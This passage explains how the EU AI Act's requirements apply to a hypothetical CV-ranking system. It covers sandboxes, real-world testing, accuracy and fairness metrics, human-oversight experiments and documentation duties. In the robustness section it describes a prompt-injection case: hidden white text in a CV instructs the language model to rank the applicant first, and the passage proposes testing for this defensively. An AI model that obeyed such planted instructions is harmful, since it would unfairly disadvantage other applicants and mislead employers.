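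Article 57 requires each member state to have at least one sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, alone or jointly with other states. The 2026 amendment postponed this deadline by a year, according to Osborne Clarke's marked-up text. The amendment also allows the AI Office to set up an EU-level sandbox for the systems it supervises, which include many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model.

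The provider and the authority agree on a plan that covers the project's aims, methods, conditions and length. If a test reveals a significant risk that nobody can effectively reduce, the authority can stop the test. Data protection authorities must be involved if the system processes personal data. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the provider can use as evidence of compliance. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies must take the report "positively into account", but it does not replace the conformity assessment.

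Authorities cannot fine a sandbox participant for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the sandbox plan and follows their guidance in good faith. The participant is still liable for any damage it causes to others. Sandboxes are free for small and medium-sized companies, apart from exceptional costs.

Article 59 also lets some participants reuse personal data lawfully collected for another purpose, but only for systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, the environment, transport and public administration. Commercial recruitment software would not normally qualify. The participant must show that anonymised or synthetic data would not be enough, keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards.

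#### What Spain's pilot produced

Spain ran the first AI sandbox in the EU. According to *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), an announcement by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service, the programme received 44 applications, and 11 systems completed it. Participants received training on the law, analysed and adapted their systems, and then checked whether the systems complied. The main product was a set of guides, including AESIA's guide to risk management.

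The pilot suggests that companies could use help understanding the Act, but it is weaker evidence that sandboxes make systems safer. In a manual for its compliance checklists, AESIA describes the Spanish sandbox as a theoretical test environment that focuses on training and advice. The ministry's announcement includes no test results or examples of harms that the participants found or prevented. The participants also volunteered, so they may have been more willing to comply than other companies.

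Later sandboxes may work differently. ZEVEDI (2026), a German centre for research on digitalisation, reports from its own pilot project that the main functions of sandboxes under the AI Act are not yet settled. They could focus on helping authorities learn, supporting innovation or testing systems.

Timing is a problem for companies with products on the Annex III list, because a sandbox that opened on the last permitted day, 2 August 2027, would have only four months before the duties for these products begin. Spain's sandbox ran for about 14 months, from April 2025 to June 2026. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) cites a count from August 2025 in which only Spain had a working sandbox and 16 member states had not announced any plans. Other states have had time to catch up since.

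### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

The ranking company may want an employer to try the software on real applicants for real vacancies before release. Article 60 allows this outside a sandbox, and the test does not count as release if the company meets the conditions. The main ones are:

- The market surveillance authority must approve a test plan. If it does not answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out.
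- The company must register the test in the EU database.
- The test may last up to six months. The company can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority and explains why.
- Applicants must give informed consent before they take part. They can withdraw at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and can ask the company to delete their data.
- Suitably qualified people at the company and the employer must oversee the test.
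- It must be possible to reverse or disregard the software's rankings.

The authority can demand information and carry out unannounced inspections. The company must report serious incidents and suspend the test if it cannot immediately reduce the danger. Law enforcement tests do not require consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but these tests must not harm the people involved, and their data must be deleted afterwards.

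These safeguards are hard to apply to hiring. Article 61 requires consent to be freely given, but applicants may fear that they won't get the job if they refuse. Those who refuse may also differ from those who agree, which would make the results less representative. If a recruiter gives the job to someone else because of a faulty ranking, the employer cannot easily reverse the decision.

One solution is for recruiters to choose candidates as usual while the software ranks the same applicants in the background. The company can then compare the results without affecting anyone's chances. But it would not learn how recruiters behave when they can see the ranking, including whether they stop reading the lower-ranked applications. The company could study that safely by asking recruiters to work through invented applications.

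The 2026 amendment extended real-world testing to more products. Article 60, which previously covered only the uses in Annex III, now also covers AI in products under Section A of Annex I, such as lifts. A new Article 60a lets member states allow similar tests for products under Section B, such as cars. A member state must first adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission.

Article 60a keeps most of the safeguards in Article 60, including informed consent, the time limit and inspections. The provider must also agree a test plan with the authority. But the European Parliament and Council left out registration in the EU database and the ability to reverse the system's decisions. They do not explain either omission in the recitals, but they probably left out the second because some actions, such as a car braking, cannot be undone.

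### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Under Article 9(5), a provider must reduce risks until the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable". The Act does not specify who makes this judgement or how much risk to fundamental rights is acceptable. In practice the provider decides, usually with no outside review before release.

Critics object that this lets a company decide how much discrimination other people should put up with. The available guidance does little to answer this objection. AESIA tells providers to begin by setting their "risk appetite", a term from corporate risk management for the amount of risk an organisation is willing to take. Punzi and colleagues ask providers how they define acceptable residual risk, but leave the answer to them. The European standard on AI risk management might help, but it was still a draft in May 2026, according to its Slovenian edition (Slovenski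 inštitut za standardizacijo, *AI Risk Management*, 2026).

There is also some evidence that companies are poorly prepared to make the judgement. For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) interviewed providers, deployers and experts in five fields, including employment. FRA (2025) said in its press release that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights. The study was small, with 38 interviews in five countries, according to Agence Europe's *European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights calls for better assessment*. The fieldwork took place in 2024, when the EU was still adopting the Act, so some companies may have learned more since.

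Defenders can reply that product law has always worked this way. The EU's 2017 medical device regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce residual risk until it "is judged acceptable", and it sets almost the same order of measures: safe design, then protective measures, then information and training. No legislator could set one numerical limit for products as different as pacemakers and contact lenses, or for software that ranks job applicants and software that monitors water pressure. A fixed limit could also become outdated as technology improves, and companies might stop reducing risks once they reached it.

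This reply explains why the Act contains no single figure, but it is less convincing for fundamental rights, which are harder to measure than physical safety. A notified body also checks most of the riskier medical devices, and the patient put at risk by a device usually benefits from it. Ranking software saves the employer time but puts the applicant at risk.

Other laws still limit the provider's freedom. EU equality law forbids employers to reject applicants because of their sex or ethnic origin, with narrow exceptions. A practice that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group is lawful only if it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. If the ranking company finds that its software ranks women lower because of career gaps, it cannot justify this by calling the residual risk acceptable. Equality law gives much less guidance on how rare an unexplained error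 must be before the company can sell the software, so the company will have to set its own figure and defend it if an authority asks.

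## Data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight

The tests that Article 9 requires must show that the system meets the other requirements. Four articles describe the properties the system must have: Article 10 on data, Article 12 on automatic logs, Article 14 on human oversight, and Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke publishes, none of the four sets a numerical performance level, so the provider has to choose both what to measure and how good the result must be.

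### The data behind the system

Developers normally use three sets of data. They fit a model to training data, tune it with validation data, and check the finished system on testing data that was not used earlier. Under Article 10, all three sets must be relevant to the system's intended purpose and represent the affected people well enough. They must also have as few errors and gaps as possible and suit the place and setting in which deployers will use the system. For example, CVs from Irish software engineers would be poor test data for a hiring tool sold to Spanish hospitals.

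The provider must also record where the data came from, how it cleaned and labelled them, and what it assumes the data measure. It must look for and take measures against biases that could harm people or lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps in the data.

For a system developed without training a model, Article 10(6) applies these rules only to the testing data. The ranking company buys its language model and does no training itself, and Punzi and colleagues' checklist for such a company refers only to testing data. This reading is practical because the company cannot inspect its supplier's training data. The wording is less clear, because the exception covers systems "not using techniques involving the training of AI models", and a language model is the product of training. The company should be ready for an authority that applies the rules to the training data as well.

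To show compliance, an engineer could compare the test CVs with the applications that employers receive, by language, occupation, age, sex and file format. Punzi and colleagues would also ask how the company checked any translations, and whether the people who labelled the CVs knew the jobs. Buscemi and colleagues add a log of every change to the data, so that an assessor can trace a test result to the version of the data that produced it.

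The hardest part of measuring the software's accuracy is labelling each test applicant with the right answer. No test can show whether someone would have been good at a job in the way that a laboratory can show whether a mole is cancerous. The company could use recruiters' past decisions as labels, but then software that copies prejudiced recruiters will look accurate. It could use later performance at work, but only for people who were hired. Article 10 requires the company to document its assumption about what the labels measure, but gives no guidance on which assumptions are acceptable.

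### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company needs some information about applicants' ethnicity to check directly whether its software treats ethnic groups equally. The GDPR generally prohibits using this information because it belongs to the "special categories" of personal data, along with data on religion, health, trade union membership and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not special categories, so a comparison of men and women falls under the ordinary data protection rules.

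Article 4a, which the European Parliament and Council added in the 2026 amendment, creates an exception. Providers of high-risk systems may process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The article replaces Article 10(5), which many guides still cite, and keeps its six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
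2. The provider limits reuse of the data by technical means and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
3. The provider strictly controls and documents access, and only authorised people with a duty of confidentiality can see the data.
4. No other party receives the data or has access to them.
5. The provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
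6. The provider's data protection records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The first condition means that the ranking company should start with invented applicants, such as pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, because these contain no real person's ethnicity. But the company cannot use these pairs to find out whether the software undervalues things that differ between real careers, such as degrees from particular countries. For that it needs real applications and the applicants' ethnicity, so it can argue that it meets the condition.

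The fourth condition is awkward for a company that sends CVs to another firm's language model. The company can keep the ethnicity labels on its own computers and match them with the scores afterwards, but a CV may itself mention a mosque or a trade union. It is unclear from Article 4a how the condition applies to a supplier that processes the text on the company's behalf, or whether an outside auditor counts as another party.

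The exception now extends to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of other AI, under the same conditions. An employer could therefore check its own shortlists for bias, though Article 4a does not oblige it to. Article 4a already applies, because lawmakers wanted providers to be able to look for bias while preparing for the high-risk duties. But it does not help providers obtain the data, because applicants can decline to state their ethnicity.

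### What "an appropriate level of accuracy" leaves open

Suppose that 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are suitable. A tool that rejects everyone is right about the 900 unsuitable applicants, so it is 90% accurate, and useless. Now take a tool that selects 150 people, 80 of them suitable:

| | Suitable | Unsuitable |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 80 | 70 |
| Rejected | 20 | 830 |

This tool is right about 80 + 830 = 910 applicants, so its accuracy is 91%. The two tools are only one percentage point apart in accuracy, but two other measures show important differences between them. The detection rate, which engineers call recall, is the share of suitable applicants that the tool finds, here 80 out of 100. Precision is the share of selected applicants who are suitable, here 80 out of 150, or about 53%.

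A stricter tool might select only 60 people, 50 of them suitable.

| Tool | Accuracy | Detection rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everyone | 90% | 0% | cannot be calculated |
| Selects 150, of whom 80 are suitable | 91% | 80% | 53% |
| Selects 60, of whom 50 are suitable | 94% | 50% | 83% |

The strict tool has the highest accuracy, and an employer that wants a short list of good candidates may prefer it. But it rejects half of the suitable applicants, whereas the less strict tool rejects a fifth. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but does not specify which of these measures to use.

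In *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, a legal and technical analysis from April 2026, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues note how the European Commission explained accuracy in its request for technical standards. Accuracy here means a system's ability to perform the task it was designed for, as distinct from statistical accuracy. This definition rules out the tool that rejects everyone, but it does not help a provider choose between the other two.

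### Four choices behind the figure

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a provider makes four value judgements before it can call a system accurate enough. It chooses the measures, how to balance them, how to take the measurements and the threshold for a pass. Their main example is software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. One such app has a claimed accuracy of 99.8%, but melanoma is so rare that an app that never detected it could score about as well.

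Choosing a measure means deciding which errors matter. Ordinary accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a suitable applicant and selecting an unsuitable one. A provider that considers one error worse can give it more weight, but it must specify how much more.

Many popular measures combine several others, and the combination can change which tool looks best. The F1 score, a kind of average of precision and detection rate, is 0.64 for the generous tool and 0.625 for the strict one, even though the generous tool is less accurate. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues favour reporting each measure separately, because a combined score hides which errors the system makes.

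The measurement depends on the test data and on how the provider accounts for chance. One common method, bootstrapping, recalculates the score on many random samples drawn from the test data to measure how much it varies. If the test data contain too few people from some group, neither the score nor the margin of error will be reliable for that group.

An obvious benchmark for the threshold is the performance of the people who do the job now, but it is unclear whether the software should match the average recruiter or the best one, and on one measure or all of them. The threshold also needs to be higher for software that replaces a specialist's check than for software that adds a check where none existed.

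Annex IV of the Act requires providers to justify their choice of measures in the technical documentation and to report accuracy for specific groups. Providers must also give some of these figures to deployers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the coming European standards to regulate the procedure and leave the value judgements to providers. They illustrate their argument with one medical use, melanoma, and did not study how providers choose measures. They picked melanoma partly because experts' labels make such software comparatively easy to score, so hiring software is likely to be harder.

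### When results differ between groups

Suppose that half of the 1,000 applicants are women and that 50 men and 50 women are suitable. The generous tool finds 46 of the suitable men and 34 of the suitable women, for detection rates of 92% and 68%. Of the 20 suitable people it misses, 16 are women. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference in rates, since the 95% confidence intervals are about 81% to 97% for men and 54% to 79% for women.

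Another measure may show no difference. If the tool selects 75 men and 75 women, its selection rate is 15% for both sexes, and a company that checked only selection rates would report equal treatment. A third measure, precision, would show a difference, because 61% of the selected men are suitable but only 45% of the selected women are.

A provider also cannot always equalise every measure across groups. If 60 of 500 men and 40 of 500 women are suitable, a perfect tool selects exactly those 100 people. Its detection rate is 100% for both sexes, but it selects 12% of the men and 8% of the women. To make the selection rates equal, it would have to reject suitable men or select unsuitable women.

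Articles 10 and 15 do not name a fairness measure. For ranking software, the case for using the detection rate is strongest, because it shows how often suitable applicants in each group miss out on a chance of a job. A company that reported equal selection rates but left out the detection rates of 92% and 68% would struggle to defend that choice if an authority asked for its data.

Accuracy is also hard to measure for small groups. If five of the suitable women are over 55 and the tool finds three of them, the detection rate is 60%, but the confidence interval runs from 23% to 88%, which is too wide to be of much use. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that balancing test data on several characteristics at once takes a very large data set, so discrimination against people with a particular combination of characteristics can go unnoticed.

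### Robustness and cybersecurity

A system can do well on clean test data and fail in ordinary use. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Backup or fail-safe plans are one way to achieve this. A system that keeps learning after release must also avoid feedback loops. For example, if ranking software learns from recruiters' choices, and recruiters mostly choose from the top of the list, the software learns from its own earlier rankings.

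An engineer could submit the same CV in several layouts, with a few spelling mistakes and on different days, and measure how much the score changes. The engineer could also cut the connection to the language model and check that the software reports a fault instead of giving everyone a low score. Punzi and colleagues list supplier updates and outages among the events that can produce unfair scores, so the company should repeat its tests whenever the supplier changes the model. Buscemi and colleagues also recommend tests under extreme loads and checks for drift, where incoming data gradually become different from the data used in development.

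Article 15(5) requires the provider, where appropriate, to guard against people who tamper with training data or bought components, craft inputs that make the model fail, or extract confidential information. With ranking software, an applicant might hide a line of white text in a CV that instructs the language model to put them first. The company can test for this by adding such lines to the CVs of weak applicants and counting how many rise in the ranking.

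The 2026 amendment added a shortcut for cybersecurity. Authorities must treat a high-risk system as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that law. The system must still meet the accuracy and robustness parts of Article 15. Software that customers use purely as an online service may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, so the ranking company should not assume it can use the shortcut.

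An engineer can always devise another fault or attack, so the requirement to be "as resilient as possible" doesn't define when testing is complete. Passing a test shows only that the software withstood the attacks the testers thought of. The provider will have to explain why it stopped testing where it did.

### Automatic logs

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and let the provider and deployer monitor the system in use. Only the logs of remote biometric identification systems have required minimum contents: the time of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

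The ranking company has to decide for itself what to log. Sensible entries would include the software and language model versions, the CV, the score, any faults, whether the recruiter opened the application and what they decided. An engineer can test the logs by picking an old ranking and trying to reconstruct from them how it was produced.

How much detail the logs need is unsettled, and the GDPR limits it by requiring companies to keep no more personal data than they need. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Six months of logs may be too little to reveal unequal treatment at a small employer, which could need years to receive 100 suitable applications.

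### What human oversight requires

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it goes wrong
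- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

For remote biometric identification, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

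The ranking company could show recruiters the reasons for each score, let them move applicants up the list and let them switch the ranking off. An engineer can demonstrate in a few minutes that these functions work, but showing that recruiters will use them at the right moment is much harder. The generous tool rejects 850 people, 20 of whom are suitable, so a recruiter would have to read about 42 rejected applications to find each suitable applicant.

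### Do people catch a system's errors?

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people correct a biased hiring tool. They analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online in the United States. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White, two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and all four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants first chose without help and then saw recommendations from simulated AI with varying degrees of racial bias.

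For well-paid jobs, the probability that a participant chose mostly White candidates was 49% without AI. It rose to 90% when the AI recommended only White candidates and fell to 9% when it recommended no White candidates. Under moderate bias, which the researchers modelled mainly on the behaviour of real language models, participants chose White candidates at about the same rate as the AI recommended them. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who considered them poor.

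The experiment is a limited guide to real hiring because the participants were not professional recruiters, they had little time, and no real jobs were at stake. The four main candidates were also equally good, so following the AI was never a mistake in any single decision. This makes the result more worrying for Article 14, because the discrimination is visible only across many decisions, and a recruiter who looks at one shortlist sees three qualified people and nothing to correct.

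Professionals behaved differently in an experiment by the European Commission's research centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had done well in an earlier task. One group had no AI. A second got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. A third got advice from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers warned the third group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

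These participants often ignored the advice, even though following it would have earned most of them more. They were also no more likely to follow the fair model than the generic, discriminatory one. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. The fair model removed that preference, while the generic model turned it into discrimination against women and also produced discrimination against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that their participants distrusted algorithms rather than showing automation bias. EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

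The two experiments found different results on how closely people follow AI, perhaps because one used paid professionals and the other used evenly matched candidates. In both, biased advice made decisions more biased even though a person had the final say. The second experiment also casts doubt on warnings as a safeguard. Article 14 requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, but the professionals in this experiment knew that their tool could discriminate, and its biased advice still affected their decisions.

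Better design may help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. Rejecting the software's advice should therefore take no more clicks than accepting it. An experiment on parole decisions, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), found that fairness explanations made decisions by people working with AI fairer. Explanations do not guarantee fairer decisions, though, since the participants in the Commission's study also saw how each characteristic had affected the grade.

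Higher accuracy can make human oversight worse. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruiters at the Danish job site Jobindex, cites earlier research in which experienced recruiters benefited from lower-quality AI but did worse than inexperienced colleagues when the AI was good, probably because they stopped paying attention. A provider that improves its software to meet the accuracy requirement in Article 15 may need to check again that it meets the human oversight requirement in Article 14.

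### Turning the articles into checks

Researchers have begun to translate these articles into things an assessor can check. Buscemi and colleagues grouped the Act's requirements under eleven headings and listed the controls or tests that could verify each one. They are trying the list on software that detects cyberattacks on vehicles at Scania, a Swedish manufacturer. For the properties in this section, the balance is uneven:

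| Heading | Controls | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 |
| Robustness and safety, including accuracy | 2 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 8 | 1 |
| Fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Record-keeping | 4 | 0 |

A provider that followed the list could confirm that a manual override exists without finding out whether anyone uses it correctly. The entries on data governance mostly concern privacy, and the check for under-represented groups is listed under fairness.

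Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026), in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*, automated part of the work of translating the Act into requirements for a specific system. Their tool read three documentation files for an open-source program that ranks CVs and produced 126 requirements tailored to it. Five specialists in AI ethics rated 37 requirements for this program and a medical one, and most found nearly all of them correct, complete, clear and specific. The ratings show that the tool follows the wording of the Act. Because the tool doesn't examine a program's code or run the program, it can produce a requirement to test for bias but can't detect the bias itself.

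There is a good legal argument that providers must test whether human oversight works. Article 9(6) requires testing to ensure that the system meets all its requirements, including that people can oversee it effectively. Walter (2023), in a policy brief on the draft Act, went further and argued that the law should rely on human oversight only where somebody has proved that it works for the case in question. If ordinary recruiters cannot use a system to catch errors, its design is hard to describe as allowing effective oversight, even if the provider objects that Article 14 concerns design and that providers cannot answer for the diligence of an employer's staff.

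The ranking company could run such a test with invented applications. Suppose 30 recruiters each review 20 rankings, and in five of those 20 the company has moved a clearly suitable applicant to the bottom, making 150 planted errors in total. If the recruiters catch 60 of them, the catch rate is 40%. At that rate, they would reverse the rejection of 8 of the 20 suitable people whom the generous tool rejects, and the other 12 would still be rejected.

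Planted errors of this kind would not reveal the group bias that Wilson and colleagues found. To test for that bias, the company should give recruiters rankings that favour one group and compare their shortlists with those they draw up unaided. Recruiters who know they are in a trial will probably be more careful than usual, so the company should treat the catch rate as a best case and compare it with the logs once employers start using the software.

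## Who must be told what

By the end of its tests, the ranking company will know how often its software misses suitable people and which groups it serves worst. The AI Act gives different audiences access to different parts of this information. Employers receive instructions, authorities can demand the full technical file, and the public can look up an entry in a database. Job applicants receive nothing from the company, although they will have some rights against the employer.

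| Audience | What they get | Where the duty is |
|---|---|---|
| Deployers | Instructions for use | Article 13 |
| Authorities and notified bodies | Technical documentation | Article 11 and Annex IV |
| The public | An entry in the EU database | Articles 49 and 71, Annex VIII |
| People affected by a decision | Notice from the deployer and, if they ask, an explanation | Articles 26 and 86 |
| People who talk to an AI system or see what it generates | Disclosure that AI is involved | Article 50 |

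### Instructions for deployers

Article 13 puts two duties on the provider. The provider must design the system so that its operation is "sufficiently transparent" for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. It must also supply instructions for use that deployers can understand. According to the European Commission's online text of *Article 13*, these must contain at least:

- the provider's name and contact details
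- the system's intended purpose
- the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that deployers can expect, the metrics behind them, and anything that could change them
- circumstances in which normal use or foreseeable misuse could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk
- any features that help to explain the output
- performance for particular groups of people, "when appropriate"
- what input data the system needs and, when appropriate, relevant facts about the training, validation and testing data
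- information that helps deployers to interpret the output
- changes that the provider planned in advance and covered in the first conformity assessment
- the human oversight measures
- the computing power the system needs, its expected lifetime and its maintenance, including updates
- how to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant.

The instructions must be concise and complete, which is difficult with a list this long. aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, separates information that rarely changes, such as the intended purpose, from information that depends on the model, such as accuracy. This separation would suit the ranking company, whose supplier may replace the language model several times a year. The company could keep most of the manual unchanged and issue a new page of test results each time.

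The guide also notes that the instructions overlap heavily with the technical documentation but have different readers. A recruitment agency with its own data analysts may want a table of error rates, while a bakery that hires twice a year needs to know what a score of 70 means.

Article 26 requires deployers, in this case employers, to follow the instructions when they use a high-risk system. If the ranking company writes that recruiters must open every application before rejecting it, its customers have a legal duty to do so. This could tempt the company to write demanding instructions and leave its customers responsible when they don't meet them. Article 9 limits this, because a provider cannot rely on a warning where a design change is feasible.

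### A sample entry for the ranking software

The extract below shows what part of the company's instructions might look like. The figures are invented.

| Topic | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Ranks the applications for one vacancy to help recruiters choose whom to interview. Do not use it for promotion, pay or dismissal. |
| Meaning of the score | The score (0 to 100) shows how closely a CV matches the job description. It does not predict performance at work. Ignore differences of less than 5 points, because a change of layout can move a score by that much. |
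| Accuracy | Test on 1,000 applications, of which two experienced recruiters considered 100 suitable. The software shortlisted 150 people, including 80 of the 100 suitable ones. |
| Results by group | Suitable applicants shortlisted: 41 of 50 men and 39 of 50 women; 22 of 30 people who trained abroad and 58 of 70 others. There were too few suitable applicants over 55 for a reliable figure. |
| Limits | Tested on CVs in English, French and Spanish only. CVs that the software cannot read go to the recruiter without a score. |
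| Main risk | An employer that rejects low-ranked applicants unread may lose about one suitable applicant in five. |
| Human oversight | Open every application before rejecting it. Recruiters can move an applicant up the list or switch the ranking off. |
| Updates | The company repeats these tests whenever the language model changes and sends customers the new results. |

The entry defines "suitable" as suitable in the opinion of two recruiters. Without this definition, an employer might think the 80% detection rate measures how well the software spots people who turn out to be good at the job. The entry also gives counts rather than percentages alone, so readers can see how small some groups are. The detection rate for people who trained abroad is 73%, but that group has only 30 people, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 86%.

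### How a deployer uses the instructions

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. A public hospital that uses software to rank applicants for nursing jobs would have to carry out the assessment, but a supermarket chain that uses the same software would not.

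The hospital's assessment has six parts:

1. **The process in which it will use the system.** The software ranks applications for nursing posts, and a recruiter chooses whom to interview.
2. **How long and how often it will use the system.** The hospital plans to use it for two years, with about 1,000 applications a year.
3. **Who is likely to be affected.** About 100 applicants a year are suitable, and half of those trained abroad.
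4. **The specific risks of harm to them.** The hospital has to take the provider's Article 13 information into account here.
5. **How it will carry out human oversight.** This must follow the instructions for use.
6. **What it will do if the risks materialise.** The hospital names the manager in charge and explains how applicants can complain.

The company's test results are most useful for the fourth part. In the test, the software missed 8 of the 30 suitable people who had trained abroad (27%) and 12 of the other 70 (17%). If the same rates hold at the hospital, the software will miss about 13 of the 50 suitable applicants who trained abroad and 9 of the other 50, or 22 in total. The hospital could have estimated nearly the same total from the overall miss rate of 20%, but it wouldn't have known that most of those applicants trained abroad. It might have recruiters read all applications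 from people who trained abroad before they look at the ranking.

The hospital must send the results to the market surveillance authority and update the assessment if circumstances change. In similar cases it can reuse an earlier assessment or rely on one the provider has done. The AI Office must produce a template. Under the 2026 amendment, the hospital can also refer to or copy relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for risky uses of personal data. The supermarket may also need a data protection impact assessment, and Article 26 requires it to use the Article 13 information to prepare one.

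### Technical documentation for authorities and assessors

Under Article 11, the provider has to write the technical documentation before release, keep it up to date and make it clear enough for authorities and notified bodies to check compliance. Annex IV divides the contents into nine parts:

1. A general description of the system, including its intended purpose, version and user interface. The instructions for use belong here.
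2. A detailed account of how the provider built and tested it. The ranking company would describe the language model it bought, how it adapted the model, what the software optimises for and what trade-offs it made. This part also covers data, human oversight, cybersecurity, and the dated and signed test reports.
3. The system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy for specific groups and any foreseeable unintended outcomes.
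4. The reasons why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate.
5. The risk management system.
6. Relevant changes over the system's lifetime.
7. The harmonised standards that the provider applied, or a description of what it did instead.
8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity.
9. The plan for monitoring the system after release. The European Parliament and Council require the Commission to publish guidance on this plan, with a template, by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for Annex III begin.

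Because the file includes the instructions, an authority can compare what the company told its customers with what its tests found. Article 13 requires the instructions to give results for specific groups only "when appropriate", but the third part of Annex IV requires them in the file without that qualification. A company whose software finds 92% of suitable men and 68% of suitable women must therefore record the gap in the file. It could argue that the instructions need not mention the gap, but the argument would be weak, since a recruiter who doesn't know about it cannot compensate for it.

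Ordinary software documentation falls far short of what Annex IV requires. When Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues ran their tool on the open-source program that ranks CVs, it looked for 44 facts that matter under the Act, such as the program's area of use and degree of autonomy. The tool could not determine 38 of them from the program's documentation. The program's developers had written for other programmers and had no duty to do more, so the result is weak evidence of how a company preparing for the Act would perform. But it suggests that a company starting from its existing manuals will have to write most of the file from scratch.

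#### Ten years of documents, six months of logs

Providers must keep the technical documentation, their quality management records and any decisions by a notified body for ten years. Member states must make rules to keep these documents available if a provider goes bankrupt or closes during that time.

The Act requires logs to be kept for only six months. If an applicant complains four years after a rejection, the authority could still read the test reports for the software version the employer used, but the log of how the software ranked that applicant may be gone.

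#### The simplified form for smaller firms

The 2024 text let small and medium-sized enterprises provide the Annex IV information in a simplified way. These firms have fewer than 250 staff and stay below a limit on turnover or assets. The 2026 amendment extends the option to "small mid-caps", which are too large for that category but have fewer than 750 staff and stay below higher financial limits.

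A firm that chooses the simplified route must use a form that the Commission has to create, but Article 11 sets no deadline for creating it. Notified bodies must accept the form, but the article does not require market surveillance authorities to do so, and no notified body is involved for recruitment software. The form simplifies only the presentation. A small provider still has to cover every element of Annex IV and show that its system meets the requirements, so it will save time on writing but not on testing.

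### What the public can look up

Before release, the ranking company must register itself and its software in a database run by the European Commission. According to the Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* for a trial version of the database, the company first registers as a provider and proves its identity. Each member state decides which documents it requires as proof. The company then fills in an online form for each system.

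The European Commission's online text of *Annex VIII* lists what the entry must contain. For the ranking company, this includes:

- its name and contact details
- the product's name, intended purpose and functions
- a short description of the data that the software uses and how it works
- whether the software is on the market, withdrawn or recalled
- the member states where it is available
- the declaration of conformity
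- the instructions for use.

The last item makes Article 13 more important, because registration lets applicants, journalists and competitors read the instructions that the company writes for employers. Under the European Commission's online text of *Article 71*, the public entries should be easy to navigate and machine-readable. A researcher could therefore download the instructions for every registered recruitment tool and see which providers report results for women, older people or people who trained abroad.

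Public authorities must also register when they use a high-risk system from Annex III. Their entries link to the provider's entry and summarise the fundamental rights impact assessment and any data protection impact assessment. Private deployers do not have to register, although a recital reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* would let them do so voluntarily. An applicant can therefore find out from the database that the public hospital ranks applicants with AI. The supermarket's software is also in the database, but nothing there shows that the supermarket uses it.

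#### Entries that the public cannot see

Some systems are missing from the public part of the database:

- **Law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control.** Providers register these systems in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. The entries leave out the description of how the system works, the instructions for use and the summaries of impact assessments.
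- **Critical infrastructure.** Providers register these systems at national level.
- **Tests in real-world conditions.** Only the Commission and market surveillance authorities can see these entries, unless the provider agrees to publish them.
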